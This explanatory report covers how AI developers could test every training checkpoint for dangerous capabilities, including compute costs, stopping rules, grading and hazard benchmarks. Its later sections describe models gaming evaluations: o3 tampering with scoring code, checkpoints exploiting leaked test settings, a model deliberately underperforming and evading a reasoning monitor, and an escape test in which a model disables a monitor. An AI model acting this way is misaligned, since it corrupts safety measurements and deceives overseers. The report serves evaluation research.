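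*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six open models, though only after developers had released them. The intervals between tests can be much shorter in RL. *AIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, ran a validation test every 10 steps of a 200-step run, with the same questions and interval for every method it compared.

### What reinforcement learning adds

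A multiple-choice question needs one request and one short answer, but an agent test needs a fresh computer environment for each attempt, with the right files and working tools. The test program has to connect the model, carry out its commands, record every turn, enforce a time limit and grade what the model leaves behind. The agent in *Learning What to Change* had 16 tools. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained coding agents with up to 200,000 tokens of context and used three harnesses. A model may do better in a harness it has practised with, so a developer who changes the harness during training should change it in the tests only after comparing the old and new harnesses on the same checkpoint.

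Long sessions also complicate routing requests. At each turn, the model needs the whole conversation so far, and the machine that handled the previous turn already has most of it processed in memory. A different machine would have to process it all from the start. Miles therefore keeps each session on one machine, and in its reference run it could reuse 96% of the earlier text. Poor routing could make sessions slow enough to hit their time limit, which could lower a test score without producing an error.

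The team spent 36 hours on supervised fine-tuning runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, then about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. *Olmo 3* attributes evaluation's larger share of computing in post-training partly to the long answers that reasoning models write.

Agent tests can be run before RL. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) ran a software-repair benchmark on nine checkpoints from five stages of pre-training. However, existing RL software will not supply the hazard tests. Of the 14 training frameworks that Zhang and colleagues compare, 13 can validate capability gains, but none has a mechanism for auditing risks such as unsafe behaviour.

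### Isolating hazard tests

When a model answers a knowledge question, the test program only has to read text. In a cyber hazard test, the model gets a target to attack and the tools to try. To estimate a model's maximum ability, OpenAI also runs such tests without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. Preventing harm then depends more on how well the test environment is isolated. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of this kind.

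Frequent testing makes even rare containment failures matter. With 100 checkpoints, 200 tasks and five attempts at each task, a developer would run 100,000 sessions. If each session had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a containment failure, the chance of at least one across all sessions would be about 10%. Stricter isolation lowers that risk but can make the scores less accurate. A task that requires a software download will fail without internet access unless the developer supplies a local copy, and the score will then understate what the model can do.

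Since the incident, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for all research that runs model-written code. It has started arranging its networks so that one compromised task or service does not on its own open a route to the internet or to other internal systems. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing access rights, and it is investing in having its own models test the boundaries with simulated attacks. The problem also affects tests run by outside laboratories, and OpenAI said it would review how it handles their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards.

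OpenAI says the new standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, but had to review each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI also paused RL on its latest models intended for release for two weeks to expand its monitoring and to strengthen and attack-test its research environments, so isolation accounts for only part of the delay. On August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many training and evaluation tasks for Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments, with safety and alignment work given priority.

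Members of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference in early August that the upgrade slowed testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). If a developer keeps training at full speed while its test environments are out of service, untested checkpoints accumulate. OpenAI's pauses in training limited that backlog but further delayed its models.

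## The compute bill and ways to reduce it

Testing every checkpoint requires staff, isolated environments, and processors that the developer could otherwise use for training. The cost depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes during the tests. A suite of short questions adds a percent or two to the cost of a large training run, but a suite of long agent tasks can nearly double it.

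### Estimating the cost

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6*ND* arithmetic operations. *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which in some designs is only a fraction of the total. For each token, the processors perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Testing requires only the prediction, so a test that uses *T* tokens costs about 2*NT* operations. As a share of the training run, one tested checkpoint costs

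2*NT* / 6*ND* = *T* / 3*D*.

A larger model takes more compute to test, but training compute grows by the same factor, so the ratio of testing to training compute does not depend on model size.

A model that trains on 20 trillion tokens and is evaluated every 20 billion tokens has 1,000 checkpoints to test. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so a suite of short questions that uses 1 billion tokens takes about one 60,000th of the training compute per checkpoint, or about 1.7% for all 1,000.

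Suppose the suite has 100 agent tasks, and the model attempts each one five times, using 100 million tokens per attempt. That is 50 billion tokens per checkpoint, 2.5 times as many as the model trains on between checkpoints. A test token takes a third as much compute as a training token, so testing every checkpoint takes about 83% as much compute as training.

Evaluators already allow attempts of this length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Models had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and 50 million for each of 71 shorter hacking tasks. If every attempt used its full allowance, testing one checkpoint would take about 18 billion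 tokens, and testing 1,000 checkpoints would cost 30% as much as the example run. Actual use would be lower, because an attempt ends once the model succeeds.

The share rises when *D* is small. *Pythia*, a set of 16 open models built for studying training, has 154 public checkpoints per model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, cites a warning by Perlitz and colleagues that testing so many checkpoints may cost more than pre-training.

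### Processor time and reinforcement learning

Two tests with the same number of operations can take very different amounts of processor time. In training, a processor handles many tokens at once. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the processor fetches the weights from memory again at each step, so much of its capacity sits idle. Running many attempts together uses some of that idle capacity. If generation still ran at a quarter of training's efficiency, the short questions would take about 7% of the run's processor time and the agent suite more than 300%.

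For agents, a second effect lowers the compute estimate. An agent's token count usually includes the conversation so far, counted again at every turn. In a series of contests between hacking agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) counted 13.1 million input tokens and 0.7 million generated ones, so the total was about 95% input. A server can avoid reprocessing most of that input, as Miles did for 96% of the earlier text. At those rates, a server would need to process only about 9 million tokens of an attempt counted as 100 million. The agent suite would then use about 7% as many operations as the example run, or 29% as much processor time with the fourfold loss of efficiency. These figures are still optimistic because the rule of thumb leaves out the extra work of relating each new token to a very long text. Developers need to measure their own reuse rate before trusting any estimate for agent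 tests.

The 20 trillion pre-training tokens are also the wrong base for measuring the overhead of testing in a reinforcement learning (RL) run. The model first generates attempts at about 2*N* operations per token, then trains on them at about 6*N*. If the developer trains on every attempt, a run that generates *G* tokens takes 8*NG* operations, and testing one checkpoint takes *T*/(4*G*) of the run's compute. With 1 trillion generated tokens, the agent suite uses 1.25% of the run's compute each time, so testing 80 checkpoints takes as much compute as the run itself. Those 80 tests would use less than 7% of the pre-training compute, but the team planning the RL run still needs twice the compute it would need without them.

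Tests may also become longer as RL proceeds. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. If so, *T* grows from checkpoint to checkpoint. Epoch AI considers the data on RL scaling thin and points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. However, a developer looking for dangerous skills wants to know the highest level the newest checkpoint can reach, and reaching that level requires long outputs.

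### What agent evaluations have cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000. The 21,730 attempts cost $1.84 each on average. Together they used 2.5 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the agent suite in the example could use on one checkpoint. The average cost per evaluation ranged from $13 to more than $450, depending on the benchmark. The researchers didn't run one model on one of the benchmarks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. None of the nine benchmarks covers cybersecurity.

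Higher spending often did not raise scores. On a web-navigation benchmark, one pairing of model and harness cost $171 and another $1,577, but accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Trying several settings on one checkpoint is therefore worthwhile before committing to the most expensive one for the whole series.

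The Leaderboard's prices also give an idea of what repeated testing would cost. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated that running one agent on most of these benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, usually with a single attempt at each task.

Hacking tests have been fairly cheap per attempt, even with large token limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt cost around $10 under a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The security company Irregular, which ran its own tasks for the same study, spent from under $1 to almost $100 per attempt. The total gets large because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

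Some tests of whether a model can do AI research cost more than the tokens the model uses, because it has to train other models. METR's RE-Bench gives the agent seven research problems and up to eight hours on each, with one to six high-end processors. PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents reproduce 20 research papers, also needs another model to grade the work, at $66 per paper. The table gives these costs for 1,000 checkpoints.

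| Evaluation | Cost for one checkpoint | Cost for 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| General agent benchmarks, mostly one attempt per task | about $800 | $0.8 million |
| 71 hacking tasks, five attempts each at $10 | about $3,600 | $3.6 million |
| RE-Bench, one attempt per problem, processors only | $140 to $840 | $0.1 million to $0.8 million |
| PaperBench, one attempt per paper | about $9,500 | $9.5 million |

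*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. The hacking tests would add 3.6% to the upper figure, much less than the 30% that the rule of thumb gives when every attempt uses its full allowance. Most of the dollar figures reflect what outside customers pay for access to a model. A developer can run its own model for less, but it then can't use those processors for other work.

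Calendar time can be a tighter limit than money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in total. These could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair and several people check runs in which the model may have cheated. More processors would do little to shorten these delays.

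Building the tasks costs money too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted a task. Unlike processor time, this expense does not grow with the number of checkpoints, so more frequent testing lowers the cost per result, at least while the flaws remain secret.

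Axios reports that outside evaluators often share one connection to a new model and quickly reach its usage cap. For now, only the developer could realistically run a large suite on every checkpoint.

### Testing fewer checkpoints and setting token limits

The simplest way to save compute is to test each time training compute has grown by a fixed percentage, so that tests become less frequent as the run proceeds. Suppose the model in the example matches its predecessor a tenth of the way through the run. If the developer skips all checkpoints before that point and then tests at every 2% growth in compute, about 116 checkpoints need the agent suite, and the compute it uses falls from 83% of the run's total to just under 10%. Testing at every 5% growth reduces this to about 47 checkpoints and 4%.

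Running the tests that need little compute on every checkpoint, and the heavier ones only when triggered, can save more. Short questions on all 1,000 checkpoints use the equivalent of 1.7% of the training run's compute. If their scores or a change in the training trigger the agent suite 20 times, that adds another 1.7%. Written questions can miss practical skills, so it makes sense to include a few short agent tasks in the tests run on every checkpoint.

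The developer can also lower the token limit on each attempt, but a limit that is too low understates a model's ability. The safe limit depends on the kind of task. For software repair, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so lowering the limit would be risky there.

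One run with a high spending limit is enough to compare many lower limits, because the transcripts record how much an agent had spent when it succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for security agents by replaying finished attempts with a cap of $0.80 each. Success rose with the budget on a set of hacking tasks, but on a test of defensive work the most expensive runs were not necessarily the best. METR (2026) discusses setting the limit high enough for the success rate to level off, and notes that this gives no clear answer if the rate never levels off.

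Another way to choose a limit is by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that it first falls as the limit rises, because more attempts succeed, and later climbs because failing attempts run longer. The limit with the lowest cost per success is economical for routine tests, but it is a poor guide to the worst case because a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay far more per success.

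Agents sometimes waste tokens by repeating an answer. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to end an attempt when the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. A developer could add this check without changing the tasks, but would have to apply the same rule at every checkpoint.

### Choosing questions to suit the checkpoint

A fixed set of questions is inefficient for a model that is still learning. Early checkpoints fail nearly all the hard questions and late ones pass nearly all the easy ones, so the developer spends compute on answers it could have predicted. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* adapts a method from school and university testing in which each answer determines the next question.

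The method gives each model an ability score, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*. Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The probability that a model answers correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>).

A question provides *a*²*p*(1 − *p*) information about the model's ability. This is largest when *p* is 50%, which happens when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability. If two questions have the same discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides about five times as much information as one that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly. The program gives the model the most informative question, updates its estimate of θ from the answer, and repeats until it has used up its allowance.

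The researchers tried this method on their pre-training checkpoints with six benchmarks. On the knowledge test MMLU, using one fiftieth as many questions, it predicted results on a related benchmark better than random selection did, and its scores fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next. With ten questions per test, its scores fluctuated less than half as much as those from another way of choosing small question sets. Less fluctuation makes a real rise easier to see, which is particularly useful in a long series of tests.

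This method is hard to use for dangerous capabilities for two reasons. First, the researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 earlier models, and a new, secret hazard suite has no such results. Second, the method avoids questions that look far too hard for the model, but an unexpected success on one of those may be exactly what the developer needs to know about. The developer could set aside part of the allowance for the hardest questions and ask them at every checkpoint.

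Agent tasks offer less room for savings. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut the compute for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but they have cut it for agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The agent figure comes from Ndzomga, whose method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the ranking of the agents well, but it predicted their scores on the full benchmark much less reliably, especially when the agents used an unfamiliar harness.

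A developer could use such a shortened suite to check whether a checkpoint has improved on the last one. The suite would be a weak basis for deciding whether a score has reached an alarm threshold, because that depends on the score, not the ranking. Ndzomga's rule also requires enough tasks of medium difficulty. It was unstable on one scientific programming benchmark because only four tasks were of medium difficulty, and it would have the same problem on a hazard suite that earlier models mostly failed.

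Adaptive selection can also apply to whole skills. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had a model divide mathematics into 78 skills and write roughly 8,500 problems. Their program can then test the skills whose scores are most uncertain and estimate the rest from related ones. These estimates depend on similar skills having similar scores, which is reasonable for algebra and calculus. But the method might miss a dangerous laboratory technique if the model had learned it without learning related ones.

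### Stopping a test early

AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves compute by stopping a test when further attempts would add little information. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the statistics, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives a shorter account. Optstop is easier to apply to a new suite than adaptive question selection because it does not need data from earlier models.

As results arrive, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97%. It does this for repeated attempts at a single task and for the whole group of tasks. Testing of either can stop under two rules:

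- **Precision.** The interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose in advance. A width of 5 percentage points means that the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way.
- **Stabilisation.** The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to its recent widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and shows no sign of becoming steeper.

If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

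Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 will all fail, and an evaluator who stops there may conclude that the model lacks the ability. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points requires an actual interval narrower than 1 point. The tool also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

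Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, marks from 0 to 10, and continuous values) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran all the attempts while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so the shortened test could be compared with the full one on the same answers. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, and 81% on average. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and by at most 2.2.

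These results don't show how much a developer would save on dangerous capability tests. The experiment used only public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. The average saving was 73% for pass-or-fail scores, which hacking tasks usually produce, compared with 95% for continuous scores. The agent suite in the example has 500 attempts, a quarter of the number in the experiment, and Pilditch notes that smaller designs leave less room to stop early. Even the smallest saving in the experiment, 57%, would reduce the compute for that suite from 83% of the training run's to 36%, but nobody has shown that dangerous capability tests would achieve it.

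The guard for rare successes switches off above a 1% success rate, so it also played no part in the main experiment, where even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately. The guard would also be off for a model that breaks into a well-defended system on 3% of attempts, which could be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying.

Optstop can also end a test before the model has tried every task. In the setting with the largest saving, it would have stopped after 54 attempts, leaving at least 146 of the 200 tasks untried. That hardly affects an average score, but in a hazard suite, one of the untried tasks might be the first that any checkpoint could solve. A developer could require at least one attempt at every task before optstop may end the test.

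AISI suggests that evaluators first apply the tool to finished results, then run it without letting it stop any tests, and only then allow it to end tests early. A long series of checkpoints suits this well, because the developer can compare the shortened and full scores on the first few dozen checkpoints. The tasks must come in random order, and using the same order for every checkpoint would help ensure that neighbouring checkpoints attempt the same tasks before the tool ends the test.

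For routine checks, the developer may not need precision of 2.5 points either way. If the alarm line is 35% and a checkpoint has solved 3 of its first 60 randomly chosen tasks, its true solve rate is very unlikely to exceed about 15%. Stopping once the score is clearly below the line would save more compute on weak checkpoints and leave more attempts for those near the line. Pilditch mentions stopping rules of this type, which end a test when the evidence is strong enough for a decision, but optstop does not use them.

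### The separate cost of monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' behaviour uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between types of work. This figure is not an estimate of the compute needed to test every checkpoint, because monitoring checks work the model is already doing, whereas a capability test requires running it on additional tasks. The 20% is also a share of the compute used to run the model, while the percentages for the test suites are shares of the compute used to train it.

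A developer that does both has to add the compute for each. OpenAI requires monitoring for tool-using evaluations as well as for RL training, so the agent tests would also need monitoring. At the 20% rate, monitoring would raise the compute for the agent suite in the example from 83% of the training compute to 100%.

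## Which dangerous capabilities a script can score

An automated suite can include a task only if software can score the result. Hacking tasks are often easy to score because an exploit either opens the target system or doesn't. In biology, the concern is that someone with little training could succeed in a laboratory with a model's help, which a script can't measure. A developer that tests every checkpoint can therefore track some dangerous skills directly but others only through written tests that stand in for the real task.

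### Five ways to mark an attempt

Of all graders, an exact check needs an expert least. It looks for a result that a model could hardly produce without doing the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ExploitGym's test system generates a flag during the test, and the model has to run its own code on the target machine to retrieve it. Programming tasks usually use unit tests, which are short programs that run the finished code and compare its output with the correct output.

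A script can mark multiple-choice answers just as mechanically, but a model can guess, and recognising a correct answer is easier than thinking of one. Good design makes guessing harder. A virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio has 322 questions with four to ten statements each, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the true statements. Random selection would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

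Numerical scores are easy to compute, but someone has to decide what they mean. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts how well 1,100 variants of a viral shell will package their contents, and a program compares its ranking with laboratory measurements. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is perfect agreement and a simple baseline scores 0.288. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.600 on expert advice. For three newer tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts and still described setting a threshold as difficult.

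Open-ended answers need a grader that can interpret language. A second model can compare each answer with a rubric, a marking guide that experts write in advance, but it may give credit to flawed answers that an expert would catch. Other outcomes, such as whether a novice completes an experiment, require human judgment or laboratory tests.

A test that a script can score reliably may still reveal little about harm. A script can grade a multiple-choice biology test perfectly, but passing that test is far from building a working weapon. Hacking is the main exception, because a script can check exactly whether an exploit works, and an attacker could use the same exploit.

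### How closely model graders match experts

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. A model judge gave each model a defence score for how well it held out while an automated attacker tried to talk it into helping, and a harm score for how usable its answers were once it complied. Three human experts also scored a sample of records (90 for defence). The experts agreed closely with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement.

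The judge's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. With 90 independent records, the 95% confidence interval for the defence correlation would run from roughly 0.68 to 0.85. On a 100-point scale, the judge scored 23.8 points higher than the experts on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm, so it rated the models' defences as stronger, and their harmful answers as more useful, than the experts did. Jin and colleagues use the judge to rank models but not to measure absolute risk.

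A constant error in the judge's scores matters less across a series of checkpoints than in a single test, because it doesn't change the trend, but the alarm threshold must be adjusted for it. If experts consider a harm score of 50 alarming, the equivalent on the judge's scale would be about 68. The error may also change as the model's writing style changes during training, so experts need to re-mark a small sample periodically. Changing the judge is riskier for harm scores than for defence scores. When Jin and colleagues compared judges from five model families on 90 defence and 360 harm records, the judges agreed closely on defence but much less on harm.

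Some rubrics probably produce better agreement than these. Recognising whether an answer names the one mistake an expert planted in a protocol should be easier than estimating how much a page of advice would help an attacker.

### Cyber

A script can score more of a cyberattack than of any other dangerous activity, but each test covers only part of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the limits of three kinds of test. Capture-the-flag puzzles follow attack paths that their designers planned, and leave out the work of running a campaign, such as phishing, staying inconspicuous and adapting to defenders. CVE-Bench uses real, publicly known flaws, but only in web applications, which matter less than flaws in operating systems. A cyber range is an emulated network in which the model has to chain several steps. OpenAI's range has no defenders to interrupt the attack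 and less clutter than a network in daily use.

GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 range scenarios. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would have an 81% chance of passing a scenario. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI reported the single-attempt success rate, averaged over three attempts, to measure consistency. Either rule is reasonable if the developer keeps to it throughout a training run. OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It still treated GPT-5.4 as High because it could not rule that level out.

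ExploitBench's scoring suits repeated testing. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses. A checkpoint that gets further than the last one scores higher even if neither finishes. ExploitGym gives no partial credit, so its score can stay at zero while a model gets closer to a working exploit.

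Both benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw, so neither measures whether it could have found the flaw itself. SEC-bench Pro does test discovery, using 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines. None of the three benchmarks measures whether a model can choose a worthwhile target, move through a defended organisation or use its access to cause damage.

### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI uses four written tests to judge whether a model might reach its High level for biology, which means giving a novice meaningful help. The table gives Astra's results. Each threshold is an estimate of what a strong expert would score, except on the tacit knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

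| Test | Format | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short answers on published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 questions with four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

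Whether Astra's tacit knowledge score is above the threshold depends on how the script treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. Its score is 63% if these 16 count as wrong, 90% if they count as right, and 86% if the script leaves them out. Only the 63% score is below the threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, whereas SecureBio leaves them out.

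Refusals are a particular problem for a series of checkpoints, because training a model to refuse can lower its raw score without changing its knowledge. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue for testing models both with and without their safety training. They point out that a version without safety training may not exist unless the developer makes one specially. The log should at least include the refusal rate beside every score.

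For the Critical level, which concerns helping experts with new threats, OpenAI now has four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Three use unpublished data. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. A script can compare the predictions with real measurements without anyone running a new experiment. The tests don't cover proposing a design, making it, or finding out whether it works. OpenAI also chose experiments that pose little danger themselves, so a high score would show a related skill, not the dangerous one.

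The choice of measurement also matters. OpenAI is retiring a test in which models designed DNA sequences and other software predicted how well the sequences would work. A model could have improved its score by learning the software's mistakes.

Chemistry is tested much less. OpenAI puts it in the same category as biology, prioritises the biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as indicators for both. These scores might therefore barely change if a model improved only in chemistry.

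### Why uplift trials cannot run on every checkpoint

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task, which the written tests leave out. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task, but let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference in results between the groups. If 10% of the people without the model succeed and 20% of those with it do, the model has doubled the success rate.

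Such trials need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

participants. For a rise from 10% to 20%, that is 196 per group. Even if 100 checkpoints shared one control group, the developer would need almost 20,000 volunteers, because people who have done the task once have learned from it and can't serve as novices again. Laboratory work can also take weeks, and training would move on in the meantime.

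Smaller trials can miss large effects. If the laboratory trial with 153 participants had two equal groups and 10% of the control group succeeded, about 27% of the group using the model would have had to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect.

Developers can still use occasional trials with volunteers to interpret their automated tests. If they run the written tests on the model the volunteers used, they learn which scores correspond to a measured amount of real help. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

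### AI research and development

A model that could do AI research might speed up the development of more capable models. Much of this research produces numbers that a script can read. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, the agent gets one processor and has to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as it can. Its score is the share of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original.

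PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent an open base model and five hours to improve it on a given benchmark. The score is

(*S*<sub>trial</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>) / (*S*<sub>instruct</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. *S*<sub>trial</sub> is the benchmark score of the agent's model, *S*<sub>base</sub> that of the starting model and *S*<sub>instruct</sub> that of a professionally trained version. The maximum means that the test cannot register an agent that does better than the professionals. One attempt at all 12 tasks can take 60 processor-hours, which is a lot to repeat at every checkpoint.

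Astra also solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for the High level. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. These tests give the agent a defined problem and a way to tell whether it is getting closer. They don't measure whether it can decide which question is worth studying, and OpenAI notes that the NanoGPT test does not show that an agent can design and operate a training run at frontier scale.

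### Autonomy

METR summarises a model's autonomous ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mostly involve software, so scripts can mark many of them. o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. A long time horizon shows that a model can keep working without help, but not that it could obtain money and processors or avoid being shut down.

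OpenAI has a narrower test of one step towards escape. It adds a secret instruction to 40 ordinary coding tasks, telling the model to get around the restrictions on its environment and disable a test monitoring process. The environments come in ten versions with known weaknesses. A script can easily score the outcome by checking whether the process is still running. Because OpenAI supplies both the goal and the weaknesses, success does not show that a model would try this unprompted or could escape from a well-built system.

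### How exact checks fail

An exact check is reliable only if the model can't get at the answer or the scoring code. Before o3's release, METR tested it on a RE-Bench task in which the agent tries to make a processor operation run faster. According to OpenAI's o3 system card, the model tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. In some of these, it altered the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time. METR scored successful cheating of this kind as zero.

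METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the set-up without doing the task. In one run, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. In another, it redefined the test for equality so that any answer counted as correct. An early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs across a broad set of METR's tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. Asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

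A model can also pass without tampering with the grader or solving the task as intended. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-5 had solved three challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by looking up solutions online. Agents also found the answer to one challenge in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

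Unfinished models also cheat. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was exactly one from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". METR thinks models learn to cheat on evaluations by cheating in similar tasks during reinforcement learning (RL). If so, a score could rise from one RL checkpoint to the next only because the model is getting better at cheating.

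Scripts can also miss a deliberate failure. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. These results show that Astra can underperform when told to, not that it has done so unprompted, but a script that checks only the selected option would score both cases the same way.

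### Whether cheating should count

Suppose a checkpoint solves 60 of 200 cyber tasks honestly and gets the flags for another 16 by cheating. Its score is 30% if the developer counts cheating as failure, 33% if the developer discards those 16 tasks, and 38% if the developer counts cheating as success. If the threshold for a full assessment is 35%, only the last rule triggers one.

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than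 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Scoring cheats as failures can understate a model's dangerous capabilities, although it is sensible in an ordinary benchmark. A model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, and some shortcuts require the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to break into AISI's test systems. AISI says this could have worked if those systems had been less secure. For dangerous capability tests, it makes sense to record one score that counts cheats as failures and another that counts them as successes, and to have a person investigate whenever the higher score reaches the alarm threshold.

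### How reviewers catch it

METR looked for o3's cheating in two ways. Reviewers inspected suspiciously high scores, and a monitor model read transcripts and flagged likely cases. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people checked the results. On a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the monitor found four real cases and the search for high scores found three, with two in common, for a total of five. The estimated total is about six if the two methods miss cases independently, but the true number could be much higher if both tend to miss the same well-hidden cases.

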